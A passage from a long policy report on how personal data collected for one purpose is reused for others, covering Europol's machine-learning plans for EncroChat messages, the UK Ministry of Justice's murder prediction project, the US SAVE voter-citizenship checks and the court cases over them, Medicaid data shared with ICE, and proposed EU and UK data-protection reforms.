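Alexandersson also notes that the court did not decide whether the retroactive permission is lawful. Some institutions could have brought the question to court without this obstacle, including the Parliament and the Council, which passed the amendment. Individuals can also sue Europol, though the courts have rejected several of their claims. The General Court dismissed two claims over Europol's support for national investigations, and the applicants' lawyer told Courthouse News that an appeal was possible because the judges had considered the substance. In *FF v European Union Agency for Criminal Justice Cooperation* (2026), the CJEU ended another claim, for damages over data that national authorities had sent to Europol. Most people whose data is in the unsorted datasets would not know they had a reason to sue.

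### Seven models for EncroChat messages

During this dispute, Europol was also developing models from seized data. European police had broken into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and obtained a vast number of messages. Europol planned to develop seven machine-learning models and run them once on the entire dataset to reduce the number of messages its analysts had to check, according to a supervisor's document quoted by Computer Weekly.

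The EDPS's *Opinion on a prior consultation requested by Europol* (2022), dated March 2021 and published in part a year later, describes the technique without naming the network. Europol would take models that others had trained and fine-tune some of them on data from the investigation. The models would pick out important messages and extract details such as names. Europol would use another model, for comparing faces, unchanged.

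Europol and the supervisor disagreed about whether training was a new use of the data. In November 2020, Europol said it was writing a policy on using case data for data science. Two months later it said it no longer planned to write one, because it did not regard training as a separate operation. The supervisor accepted that running a finished model over the messages was a normal part of analysing a case. It doubted that training the model was also a normal part, since ordinary software can be developed further without people's data.

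Europol's position has some merit, because training a model on a set of messages to sort those same messages for the same investigation is close to the original purpose. But Europol also meant to keep the labelled training examples because they would be useful for improving the algorithm, and it gave no end date. If it used the examples or the models in later cases, evidence from one investigation would be used to build a general police tool.

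The supervisor's other questions concerned what the models would learn:

- Europol said bias was less likely because the models had not learned only from police data. It did not explain how it would avoid adding bias from its own files during fine-tuning.
- The face-comparison model scored 99.8% on a public test set, but Europol did not show whether it worked equally well for people of different ethnicities or ages.
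- A model trained on unrepresentative data gives unreliable answers. For instance, one that has seen only pictures of guns will not recognise a chair.
- An incorrect output could spread through Europol's databases, so the supervisor wanted Europol to mark everything that came from a model.

The supervisor was satisfied that people would meaningfully review the models' results, though it wanted to know at what stage. Europol had not properly described even what it would do with the data, and the supervisor concluded that it had too little information to assess whether the plan was lawful.

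By then Europol had dropped the project. Solomon, an investigative newsroom, reports that it did so by February 2021, after the supervisor signalled that it would monitor the work more closely. Europol had initially resisted a formal consultation, arguing that machine learning posed no new specific risks, but the supervisor opened one anyway. Inspectors later found that, while developing the models, Europol had written almost nothing about how it monitored their training. All the development documents it gave the supervisor dated from after the work had stopped.

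The consultation worked better than the deletion order because it came before Europol used the models in its investigations. Europol had to explain what it was doing, could not do so adequately and gave up, so the supervisor did not have to ban anything.

### What Europol continued by 2026

Europol continued to pursue machine learning. In June 2021 it adopted *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021), the kind of policy it had said it would not write. Parts of the policy have been public since October 2024.

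In 2025 the supervisor issued eight opinions on new or changed uses of data at Europol, many of them about machine learning, according to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Europol was developing models for its Machine Learning Toolbox and wanted to use existing models to sort people into the categories required by its regulation. It was therefore proposing to use models on the kind of data that had caused the dispute, and the supervisor confirmed that the special rules from 2022 covered this data.

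Automated sorting could help bystanders if it lets Europol identify and delete irrelevant data sooner. It could also harm them, because a model may misclassify a taxi driver as an associate of a suspect after the two exchanged several messages. The result depends on how carefully staff check the model's classifications, including those that lead Europol to keep someone's data.

Europol also planned a tool to find faces in pictures and blur those of children. It paused the consultation on this tool because it was unclear which rules applied to fine-tuning a model on publicly available data. The supervisor received the first notifications of research projects under the 2022 amendment in 2025. It was still working out what counts as a research project and what counts as operational data, although the amendment already permitted such projects.

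In 2025 the supervisor stopped following up on its 2017 to 2019 inspections of Europol, partly because the agency had carried out most of the recommendations.

On 24 June 2026, the Commission proposed another regulation for Europol, which lawmakers have not yet adopted. According to *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (Bellaert, 2026), it would give the agency a larger role in data exchange and extend the duties to supply it with data, without fixing existing gaps in accountability. Statewatch, a British civil liberties charity, expects the regulation to give Europol unprecedented access to data on current and potential cross-border investigations (*New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing*, 2026).

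In July the campaign group Front-Lex asked the supervisor to ban any Europol data processing that breaks EU law (Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026)). Even if the supervisor agrees, under the November judgment it could not go to court on its own behalf if lawmakers again changed the rules in a similar way.

### Whose data went into the British murder project

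Statewatch also uncovered the British project. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describes documents about the Homicide Prediction Project. The prime minister's office commissioned the project, which began in January 2023. The Ministry of Justice worked on it with the Home Office, Greater Manchester Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The data came from the ministry, the Manchester force and the Police National Computer, which holds records from across the country. The ministry also discussed using data from the Metropolitan Police and the West Midlands force.

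Under a data-sharing agreement from May 2023, Greater Manchester Police supplied records on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses, missing people and people whose safety worried the police. The ministry also wanted "health markers", which it expected to have "significant predictive power". These markers cover mental health, addiction, self-harm, suicide, vulnerability and disability.

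The agreement shows what the police could share, but does not prove that developers used every category to train a final model. When the story broke in April 2025, The Guardian (2025) wrote only that researchers were "alleged" to be analysing victims' information. Still, a developer who expects health data to predict murder has a reason to test it. Someone who told an officer about a suicide attempt would not expect the information to be used this way.

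### What "research only" means

The ministry replied that the project was only research. In a letter to Statewatch, reported by Desmarais (2025), it said it was studying which traits make offenders more likely to kill and how useful various datasets were. By the time the Guardian reported on it, the project had a new name, "sharing data to improve risk assessment".

The ministry can reasonably defend this research. Prison and probation staff already have to judge who is dangerous, and a mistake can lead to someone's death. Researchers can test whether more data would improve those judgements without anyone acting on the results, and they may find that it would not. Introducing a new tool without such research would be worse.

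However, the project documents refer to the system's "future operationalisation", which suggests that the ministry was at least considering using it. A separate study of murder, which the ministry published in 2023, was also meant to help develop tools for predicting serious reoffending. A project can therefore be accurately described as research now and still lead to a working system later. The distinction between research and operational use also matters legally, because data protection law favours research. If a model later informs decisions about individuals, that is a new use, and its developers should have to justify it again.

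The ministry already uses predictions in this way. Its Offender Assessment System (OASys) estimates the risk of reoffending. Judges receive the scores when sentencing, and the scores also influence the choice of prison and probation decisions.

### What police records measure

Police records describe contacts between the police and the public, and each type is incomplete. A crime report depends on somebody noticing a crime and trusting the police enough to call them. A stop depends on where officers patrol and whom they find suspicious. An arrest means an officer suspected someone, which is not proof of guilt. Police records therefore share the selection problem in Rotterdam's fraud data.

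Police learn about most killings but never hear about many thefts or drug offences, so murder is a relatively reliable label. But the model would predict murder from records of earlier contact with the police, which are less reliable. A woman who repeatedly calls for help against a violent partner may have a longer record than a violent man whom nobody reports. Mental health markers have a similar gap, because police see people in a crisis but rarely see those who manage the same illness with a doctor's help.

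Statewatch argues that the system will build in bias against ethnic minorities and poor communities. Its strongest evidence is the ministry's own research on OASys, which found that its predictions were more accurate for white offenders than for Black, Asian and mixed-race offenders. This is a good reason for caution, but lower accuracy doesn't by itself show that the scores were too high for these groups.

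Statewatch also cites Home Office figures for the year to March 2018, when Black people were 8.0 times as likely as white people to be murder suspects and 4.7 times as likely to be victims. Police decisions influence who becomes a suspect far more than who becomes a victim, so biased recording probably cannot explain the whole difference. Poverty may account for some of it. A model would not separate these causes. It would assign a higher risk to everyone with a trait associated with being a suspect, such as an address in a poor district.

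Even with perfect records, murder would be hard to predict because it is rare. Suppose a force has files on 500,000 people, of whom 50 will kill someone in the next few years. A model flags 5,000 people, including 25 of the future killers. The people it flags are 50 times as likely to kill as the average person in the files, but 4,975 of them (99.5%) would not kill anyone, and the model would miss the other 25 killers. Offering all 5,000 people help with addiction might be worthwhile, but keeping them in prison longer would be unjust to nearly all of them.

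### Freedom-of-information requests as a check

Statewatch learned about the project's contents by using the UK's Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for documents. It sent a request in September 2023, and the Ministry of Justice replied ten weeks later in *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023). The ministry's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024) responded to a second request, which included a question about the system's future uses. The project was more than two years old when the findings became public in April 2025.

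Similar requests have revealed parts of Europol's work. Chloé Berthélémy requested the supervisor's inspection report on EncroChat and two other phone networks, and her request was partly successful (Berthélémy, in *EDPS inspection Europol Encrochat SkyECC #2*).

Anyone can make such a request, but they must first suspect that a project exists, and a public body can withhold what it considers sensitive. A data protection supervisor can demand internal papers that journalists never see and can order an agency to stop, while a requester can only publish the papers they receive and hope that somebody with authority reads them. Those papers may also be incomplete. The ministry blacked out parts of its agreement with Greater Manchester Police before releasing it.

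## US benefit records used for voter checks and deportation

In 2025 the US government began using Social Security files to check whether voters were citizens, and health insurance files to find people it wanted to deport. The voter checks go through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which looks people up in government files and reports what it finds. Internal government documents brought before the courts in a lawsuit show in unusual detail how officials came to reuse the records and how one out-of-date field affected voters. SAVE is not a trained model, but a model trained on that field would learn the same error.

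### From benefit applicants to whole voter rolls

Congress created SAVE in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of non-citizens who applied for certain public benefits. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now runs it. For almost forty years, an official entered a number that DHS had given the applicant, and SAVE searched mainly DHS's immigration records, according to the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). SAVE handled one person at a time. It usually could not confirm that someone born in the United States was a citizen, because DHS had no file on them.

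States had used SAVE to check voters since 2005, so that purpose was not new. In March 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials free access to systems for checking citizenship. He also told the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, to open its databases to them. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new SAVE a week later. Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, the main judgment in the case, lists three changes:

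- SAVE now covers citizens born in the United States.
- Officials can search with a full or partial Social Security number, which SAVE checks against SSA's master file.
- Officials can upload a list of people, such as a whole voter roll.

A tool for checking individual applicants could now check almost anyone with a Social Security number. Agencies made about 25 million queries in fiscal year 2024 and 200 million in fiscal year 2025. From January 2025 to April 2026, 27 states ran about 60 million voter checks.

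The Social Security number fits Koops's account of function creep better than the overhaul, which was too sudden and public to fit well. The government introduced the number in the 1930s to track workers' earnings, and over the decades it became a nearly universal identifier. Many voter records now include at least its last four digits, so an election office can link its voter roll to a benefits file that wasn't designed for elections.

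### How a check works

An election official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth, full or partial Social Security number and the reason for the check. DHS passes these details to SSA, which compares them with its master file. SSA reports whether the number, name and date of birth match. It also reports the person's recorded citizenship status, whether they were born abroad and whether they have died. If the official supplied only part of the number, SSA gives DHS the rest.

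When the file lists the voter as a citizen, SAVE reports this and the check ends. When the file suggests that the voter is not a citizen, SAVE also searches immigration records, and DHS staff may look further by hand. The immigration search requires a DHS number. If neither the election office nor SSA has one, SAVE stops and prompts the official for it, but most election offices probably can't supply it.

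Under DHS's standard agreement, election officials are to ask the voter for proof of citizenship if SAVE returns any answer other than "U.S. citizen". A voter may therefore have to produce documents either because SAVE returned evidence that they are not a citizen or because it returned too little information to tell.

### Why the citizenship field goes out of date

Since 1972 the law has required SSA to ask Social Security number applicants for evidence of their citizenship or immigration status. SSA records the status as a letter. A means a US citizen, B a foreigner who may work, and C a foreigner who may not, while other letters cover students and special cases. The field can also be blank.

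SSA uses the field to decide who may work and who qualifies for its benefits. People who later become citizens don't have to tell SSA until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit, which may be decades later. Until then, their files can still list them as foreign.

This is a form of coding bias, although the clerk may have entered the right code. The error arises because the field still serves SSA's purposes, so the agency has little reason to update it. It affects naturalised citizens almost exclusively, since citizens by birth do not naturalise. SSA's file could be correct for the great majority of Americans and still be wrong about many naturalised citizens, so a high overall accuracy rate would be little evidence of its accuracy for them.

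Suppose a nurse moves to Texas in 2005, gets a Social Security number as a permanent resident, becomes a citizen in 2015 and registers to vote. SSA's file still marks her with the letter B. If the file also contains her DHS number, SAVE can search the immigration records and will probably find that she naturalised. Otherwise, the check ends and she has to prove her citizenship. DHS handles naturalisation, so it may already hold the proof but be unable to find it from her Social Security number.

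Voters cannot always correct their SSA records before an election. One naturalised citizen in Virginia, whom the court papers call J. Doe 6, tried to do so before the November 2025 elections but could not.

### What officials knew

SSA described its citizenship information as accurate "for SSA's program purposes" and warned that it might not be current for other uses. Internal DHS privacy assessments from July and September 2025 noted "[s]hortfalls in data accuracy" that could produce incomplete or false results. They also described the new SAVE as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act, the main law on federal agencies' use of personal records. DHS nevertheless operated the system on the assumption that SSA's data were accurate.

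Sooknanan concluded that the agencies knew they were breaking the law and using unreliable data. The DHS assessments date from after the launch, so they are better evidence that DHS continued despite the problems than of what it knew in May. But SAVE's purpose was to check citizenship, so one would expect its builders to ask how SSA kept its citizenship data up to date.

### Voters whom Texas asked for proof

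Texas checked its voter roll against SAVE in 2025 and wrote to people flagged as possible non-citizens. They had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration. The state also said it would refer people to the attorney general for investigation if it deemed them non-citizens and they had voted.

Four members of the League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, gave sworn statements. All were naturalised citizens with outdated SSA records. Two sent in their documents and stayed on the roll. Texas cancelled the registrations of the other two, who were still off the roll when they made their statements. One of them learned about the cancellation only afterwards and had to make several calls to find out why.

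The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) argued that Texas had caused this harm. Its *Reply in support of emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay* (2026) points out that a SAVE search by Social Security number returns only three results: the person is a citizen, the person has died, or more information is needed. That description is fair, but Texas told one voter that SAVE records showed she was not a US citizen. The state had treated a request for more information as a finding about her, which DHS could have expected when it offered the tool to states that were looking for non-citizens.

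The League was looking for witnesses rather than counting errors, so the four people it found don't show how many mistakes SAVE made in tens of millions of checks. Travis County, which includes Austin, investigated 97 voters whom SAVE had flagged as apparent non-citizens. At least 10% were citizens, and probably as many as 21%, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026), an Associated Press report. The judgment cites an earlier figure, which Texas did not dispute, that 25% of the people flagged in the county had already proved their citizenship. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (December 2026) described a wider examination of the program, which found that 22% of those flagged were citizens.

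These figures give the share of flags that were wrong, which is far higher than the share of all voters whom SAVE wrongly flagged. By these figures, most flags may have been right. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the December study called SAVE a valuable first screen for election officials despite its unreliability.

That is a reasonable view if officials treat a flag as a reason to look further. They could start with their own files, which in Travis County would have cleared some voters without a letter. Removing people who don't reply is dangerous because eligible voters who have moved or overlook the letter lose their registration.

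A screen like this also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose SAVE flags 100 people in a county, 78 of them non-citizens and 22 of them citizens with outdated records, and the county removes the 78. If nobody corrects the citizens' files at SSA, the next check will flag them again, along with any non-citizens who have registered since. If only ten have, 22 of the 32 flags will be wrong.

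### Routine uses, public notice and computer matching

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies may do with records regardless of what the agencies have promised, unlike the consumer-protection law in the OkCupid case. Congress passed it after a public outcry over proposals for a national data centre that would have combined agencies' files, probably using Social Security numbers to match them.

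Under the act, an agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent, but there are several exceptions. The one that mattered most for SAVE is "routine use", which requires that the new purpose be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record, and that the agency has described the use in a published notice. The compatibility requirement resembles the EU's test, but the act doesn't list factors for judging compatibility, so courts have had to work out what the word means.

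An agency must publish the notice in the government's official journal at least 30 days before the new use begins and let the public comment. DHS had published at least eight such notices for SAVE since 2001, but it launched the new version in 2025 without one. The League and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued in September. DHS published its notice on 31 October and SSA followed on 12 November. By then the agencies had been sharing the data for more than five months. DHS's notice made the modified system effective immediately and the new routine uses effective on 1 December, the last day for comments.

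A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement before a federal agency discloses records for computer matching, in which agencies compare their records automatically. The amendment also specifies that it does not authorise a national data bank or a direct link between agencies' systems. This is weaker than a ban, since another law could still authorise either. Sooknanan cited these limits as evidence of what Congress had feared, but did not rule on the plaintiffs' separate claims to enforce the amendment.

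### The judgment of June 2026

In November 2025, the judge refused the plaintiffs' request for an emergency order because they had not shown that the system would cause irreparable harm. States then checked their voter rolls, and the plaintiffs returned to court with people who had lost their registrations. On 22 June 2026, thirteen months after the launch, the judge set aside the new SAVE and both notices.

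On routine use, the judge held that SSA collected citizenship data to determine who could work and receive benefits, and that checking voters for the states was not a compatible purpose. The government argued that SSA had never "collected" Social Security numbers because it issues them, but the judge answered that SSA creates a record when it attaches a number to the details on a person's application. The government also pointed out that agencies have long used the number to identify people, but that does not explain why SSA gathered the citizenship data.

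The judge found that notices published after the sharing had begun did not meet the 30-day rule. For the same reason, the judge found that the agencies had acted arbitrarily. The agencies had not heard from people who left their SSA files out of date because those people did not know the files would affect their right to vote.

A third law, the Social Security Act, makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if an agency obtained or maintained them under a law passed since October 1990. The government did not argue that SAVE complied with this rule, so the judge treated the point as conceded.

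The government relied mainly on two immigration laws. The 1986 law that led to SAVE requires a system for checking immigration status, and a 1996 law requires DHS to answer any government agency that asks about a person's citizenship for a lawful purpose. The argument is serious, because the 1996 law covers a state's question about whether a voter is a citizen. But a duty to answer does not necessarily include a right to use another agency's confidential files. The 1996 law also set up a separate scheme for checking workers' Social Security numbers, with strict limits on what SSA could reveal. Congress would have had little need for that scheme if DHS could already search SSA's records for any lawful purpose.

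### Two orders that conflicted

DHS and SSA switched off the new functions after the judgment. This conflicted with a settlement DHS had reached in Florida, where several states had sued it in 2024 because the old SAVE was too limited for their queries. DHS settled in late 2025, while the League's lawsuit was already under way, and promised searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. On 7 July 2026 the Florida court ordered DHS to restore both for the four states in the settlement.

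The next day the government asked the appeals court in Washington to suspend the June judgment. In its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security stressed that the system had handled more than a million checks a day, most of which did not concern the plaintiffs. It added that without the system, checks for commercial driving licences and some housing benefits would take longer.

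After it lost, the government also made a new argument about the Social Security Act. It contended that the confidentiality rule did not apply because SSA had issued numbers since the 1930s and collected citizenship evidence since the 1970s, long before 1990. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) criticised the late arguments when it refused to suspend the judgment, but it invited the government to ask for a full hearing on them. The government went straight to the appeals court instead.

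### The appeals court divides

On 4 September, the D.C. Circuit refused the government emergency relief by two votes to one. The majority saw no reason to grant it based on arguments the government had failed to make in time, and doubted those arguments would succeed anyway. Later laws had changed how SSA keeps its records, and the government had not shown which law covered the information SAVE used.

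The majority also rejected the argument that SAVE reveals nothing, which rested on the fact that the election official supplies the voter's Social Security number. If someone guesses your number and SSA confirms it, they learn something they did not know for certain. SSA also sends DHS the complete number when an official enters only part of it. The same reasoning could matter for other matching systems, whose operators often describe a yes-or-no answer as disclosing no data.

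The majority did not rule on the Privacy Act, but the dissenting judge, Gregory Katsas, thought that SAVE probably complied with it. Katsas read "compatible" in its ordinary sense, so that a new use is allowed if it does not conflict or interfere with the original purpose. Checking a voter's citizenship does not stop SSA from paying pensions. Some courts use a stricter test, which requires the two purposes to converge to a meaningful degree. Even under that test, Katsas considered both uses part of establishing what people are eligible for.

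Katsas has a point about the ordinary meaning of the word. But "eligibility", like "training a model", is such a broad purpose that it would rule out very few uses. SSA's warning is also hard to reconcile with Katsas's view, because data that are reliable only for SSA's purposes are poorly suited to deciding who may vote.

Katsas argued that the 30-day notice period had ended long before the judgment, so the earlier breach could not justify blocking the system in future. This reasoning would leave the notice rule with little force, because an agency could start using a system, publish its notice after somebody sued and continue using it. His argument about the states was stronger, because they had not made the government's mistakes in court but lost a tool they used to meet their own legal duties. The majority replied that the states could go back to the old version of SAVE while the appeal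 continued.

### The Supreme Court's stay and what followed

The government applied to the Supreme Court on 8 September, and on 25 September the court suspended the June judgment, with Justices Jackson, Sotomayor and Kagan dissenting. *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until the appeal is over and the Supreme Court has dealt with any request to review the result. States can use the new SAVE in the meantime, but the suspension does not settle whether the system is lawful.

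Federal law bars most states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, so the decision came too late to much affect the 3 November vote. Election experts expected only a limited immediate effect, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). The restriction ended with the election, so states can now act on SAVE results until the next 90-day period begins.

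The June judgment kept most states from using the new functions for about three months, but DHS officials continued to use SSA data in some cases to look into possible illegal voting, according to administration court filings reported by PBS News. In August DHS began its own search for non-citizens on state voter rolls. A federal whistleblower described the work as rushed and full of errors, while DHS said it was carrying out the investigation "diligently and professionally".

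The lawsuit was still a more effective check than these three months suggest, because without the evidence it produced, the public might not have learned that DHS's own staff considered the system out of compliance. But the plaintiffs had to show serious harm to get an early order, and by the time they did, states had already checked millions of people. The plaintiffs could find witnesses largely because Texas had written to the voters concerned.

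### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes. States run it and send the federal health department data on everyone enrolled, which the department needs to oversee the programme and pay its share of the costs. People in the country unlawfully generally cannot get full coverage, but Medicaid can pay for their emergency treatment, so some of them appear in the data.

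In 2025 the health department began sharing Medicaid data with DHS, whose Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency (ICE) arrests and deports people. A group of states sued, arguing that patients had given their details to get medical care and that immigrants would avoid hospitals if a visit could lead to an arrest. The government said immigration law entitled DHS to the information.

In December 2025, a federal judge in California allowed ICE to receive basic details from benefit records, such as addresses, about people who were in the country unlawfully, but not their medical information. For someone afraid of deportation, the address is the most dangerous information in the record, because ICE can use it to find them.

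In January 2026, ICE received more data than the judge had allowed, and the sharing was not paused until May. Court filings in July disclosed that ICE had passed data to the analytics company Palantir. An order that permits some sharing relies on officials to separate the permitted records from the rest before they send anything. If they send too much, the court also has to find out who else has received the data.

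### Whether a model uses these records

The public record does not show that anyone has trained a model on the Social Security or Medicaid data for voter checks or deportations. The court documents describe SAVE as comparing fields, following fixed rules and referring some cases to staff.

ELITE, an app that Palantir runs for ICE, comes closer. It shows agents a map of possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for their address, according to internal ICE material that the news site 404 Media reported on in January 2026. The material lists the health department as one source of addresses. ELITE appears to score information that may come from Medicaid, but it scores the address, not how dangerous the person is or whether ICE should deport them.

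Nobody outside ICE and Palantir seems to know how ELITE calculates the score. It could use a trained model or a simple formula that gives more weight to recent addresses. Either method could go wrong in the same way as SAVE, because a patient who moves may not tell Medicaid until they next need treatment. Agents using the old address could then arrive at the home of a family with no connection to the case. The July filings do not establish that the excess records from January ended up in the app.

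## Laws that widen, list or bind the uses of data

The judges in the SAVE case disagreed about what "compatible" means partly because Congress had not defined it. Legislators can settle more of these disputes in advance by widening the range of new uses that count as compatible, or by listing the permitted and prohibited uses. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose to go further and attach the purpose limit to the trained model. Their hypothetical case of a hospital whose voice model ends up with an insurance company is a good test of each approach.

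### The research presumption in the GDPR

If a controller reuses personal data for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR does not treat the new use as incompatible with the original one. Article 89 requires safeguards for this reuse, such as using no more data than necessary and pseudonymising them where the research allows it. The controller still needs a legal basis and, for health data, an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data.

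There are good reasons for this. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug from the 1990s causes cancer decades later needs records collected for other purposes. Many of the patients will have died or moved. If the researcher could use only the records of people who replied to a letter asking permission, the results might be misleading, because those people probably differ from the rest.

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research, but under its preamble the term should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. A company that trains a commercial model can therefore argue that it is doing research, and regulators have to judge such claims case by case.

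Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that research deserves special treatment, but object that the law does not control what researchers produce under that treatment. They would amend Article 89 so that models and anonymised datasets from research could not be used outside research. They also criticise the ordinary compatibility test because controllers apply it to themselves, using criteria they call "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary".

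### The UK's research definition and list of compatible purposes

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. Technological development counts if it meets the same description. Public health studies count only if they are in the public interest. Parliament passed the Act in June 2025, and its provisions on research and purpose limitation took effect on 5 February 2026.

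The definition helps a company that develops and publishes a new method for reading scans. A company that adjusts a chatbot to keep its subscribers would find it harder to call the work scientific. Many projects fall between these two, and because the definition uses the word "reasonably", the regulator and the courts will have to decide which of them qualify.

The act also lists purposes that are compatible with any original purpose, so the controller does not have to weigh the usual factors. The listed purposes include protecting public security, responding to emergencies, preventing crime, safeguarding vulnerable people and collecting taxes. The controller must still show that the use is necessary for the listed purpose. Training AI is not on the list. A minister can add purposes with Parliament's approval, but only to protect important public interests. This process is more open than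 the function creep Koops describes, because Parliament has to vote on each addition, but the list could still grow gradually through additions that are each reasonable.

The act is stricter about data collected with people's consent. A controller generally has to ask them again before using the data for something else. In the hospital example, this would protect the volunteers only until the hospital anonymised their recordings.

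### What the Commission proposed for the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Four of its changes to the GDPR concern the reuse of data.

The best-known amendment would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI systems, subject to certain conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Meta already relied on this basis to train on public posts, and the Cologne court accepted it. The amendment would make such arguments safer for other developers, who would no longer depend on one interim judgment.

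Another proposed change would make an explicit exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, so that developers could have small amounts of it in training sets. The Cologne judges had to compare Meta to a search engine to get around the ban. The proposal suggests that the existing law did not clearly contain such an exception.

The Commission also wanted to define scientific research. Its proposed text, quoted in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), covers work that supports innovation, "such as technological development and demonstration". The research would have to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and meet ethical standards, but it could also serve a commercial interest. According to Mondaq's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus package*, the proposal would settle whether researchers need a separate compatibility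 assessment.

Finally, the Commission proposed that pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the people in it. This resembles the EU court's ruling on the comments sent to Deloitte. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that data usually pass through a chain of organisations, each of which could reach a different conclusion about whether the same dataset is personal.

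The research definition may matter more for function creep than the AI clause, because a legal basis does not make a new purpose compatible with the old one. A draft of the member states' position in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) specifies that a developer relying on legitimate interests must still meet the GDPR's other requirements and principles. A social network that wanted to train a model on posts from 2012 would therefore still have to pass the compatibility test, unless the training counted as scientific research.

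### Where the proposals stand

None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. The Parliament and the Council must each adopt a position and then agree on a text.

The Council changed its position on AI during 2026. In April, member states opposed the new article on legitimate interests, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The June draft again accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis for AI. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that governments were due to agree on a position at the end of that month, but a group led by Germany asked for more time. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October.

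According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the agreed text would add an Article 88bis allowing developers to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever the legal basis.

The exception covered sensitive data only if they were present incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. In the June draft, the exception did not cover sensitive data that the developer needed, so the hospital could not use it for the voice model, which needs diagnoses as labels.

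The Council kept the existing definition of personal data but put part of the Commission's idea into a separate article. Under that article, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone. If that party passed the data to someone who could identify people, the GDPR would apply again.

The Parliament has not adopted a position. Its two lead negotiators, Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats, published a joint draft in June. The draft largely kept the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). It also kept most of the Commission's definition of research. Wyber reports that the two have since proposed opposing definitions. Salla's follows the OECD's description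 of research and development, while Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest and omits the sentence on commercial interests.

Other members want the law to confirm that developing, training and testing AI can count as scientific research if it meets the general conditions. Some on the far left and far right want to exclude these activities.

In October, Rudl (2026) expected the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). That date now looks doubtful, because the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in December that negotiations within the Parliament had paused after a split in the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group (*Digital Omnibus*).

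The AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026 came from the same package but is a separate law. The Parliament backed it in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment postponed duties for high-risk systems and banned "nudifier" apps, but did not amend the GDPR. Data protection regulators had wanted strict limits on using sensitive data to find and correct bias (*Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*).

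### The case for wider reuse

Supporters of the GDPR changes argue that Europe already allows much of this reuse but leaves its legality needlessly uncertain. Meta had to wait eleven months, then defend its plan in court, and still did not get a final ruling on whether the training was compatible with the original purpose. A company with Meta's lawyers can handle that delay and uncertainty, but a small company may give up or buy a model from an American competitor that trained before anyone objected.

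Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister whose government chaired the Council talks, expects the changes to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Reuse can also benefit the people in the records. Under the June draft, controllers should consider whether their aim is useful to those people and to society. The draft gives finding and removing bias as an example. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that a hospital algorithm disadvantaged Black patients only because they had access to claims, test results and records of race. A rule restricting all of these data to their first purpose would have prevented that finding.

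Supporters of a broad research definition add that commercial work can be good science. Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament, wants to define research by its purpose, methods and contribution to knowledge, whoever does it. Wyber, writing for a campaign for researchers and libraries, thinks a clear definition would serve them better than leaving every case to regulators and courts. Wyber also points out that the Commission is spending money to attract AI researchers to Europe, and it would be odd to do that while excluding much of their work from the legal definition of research.

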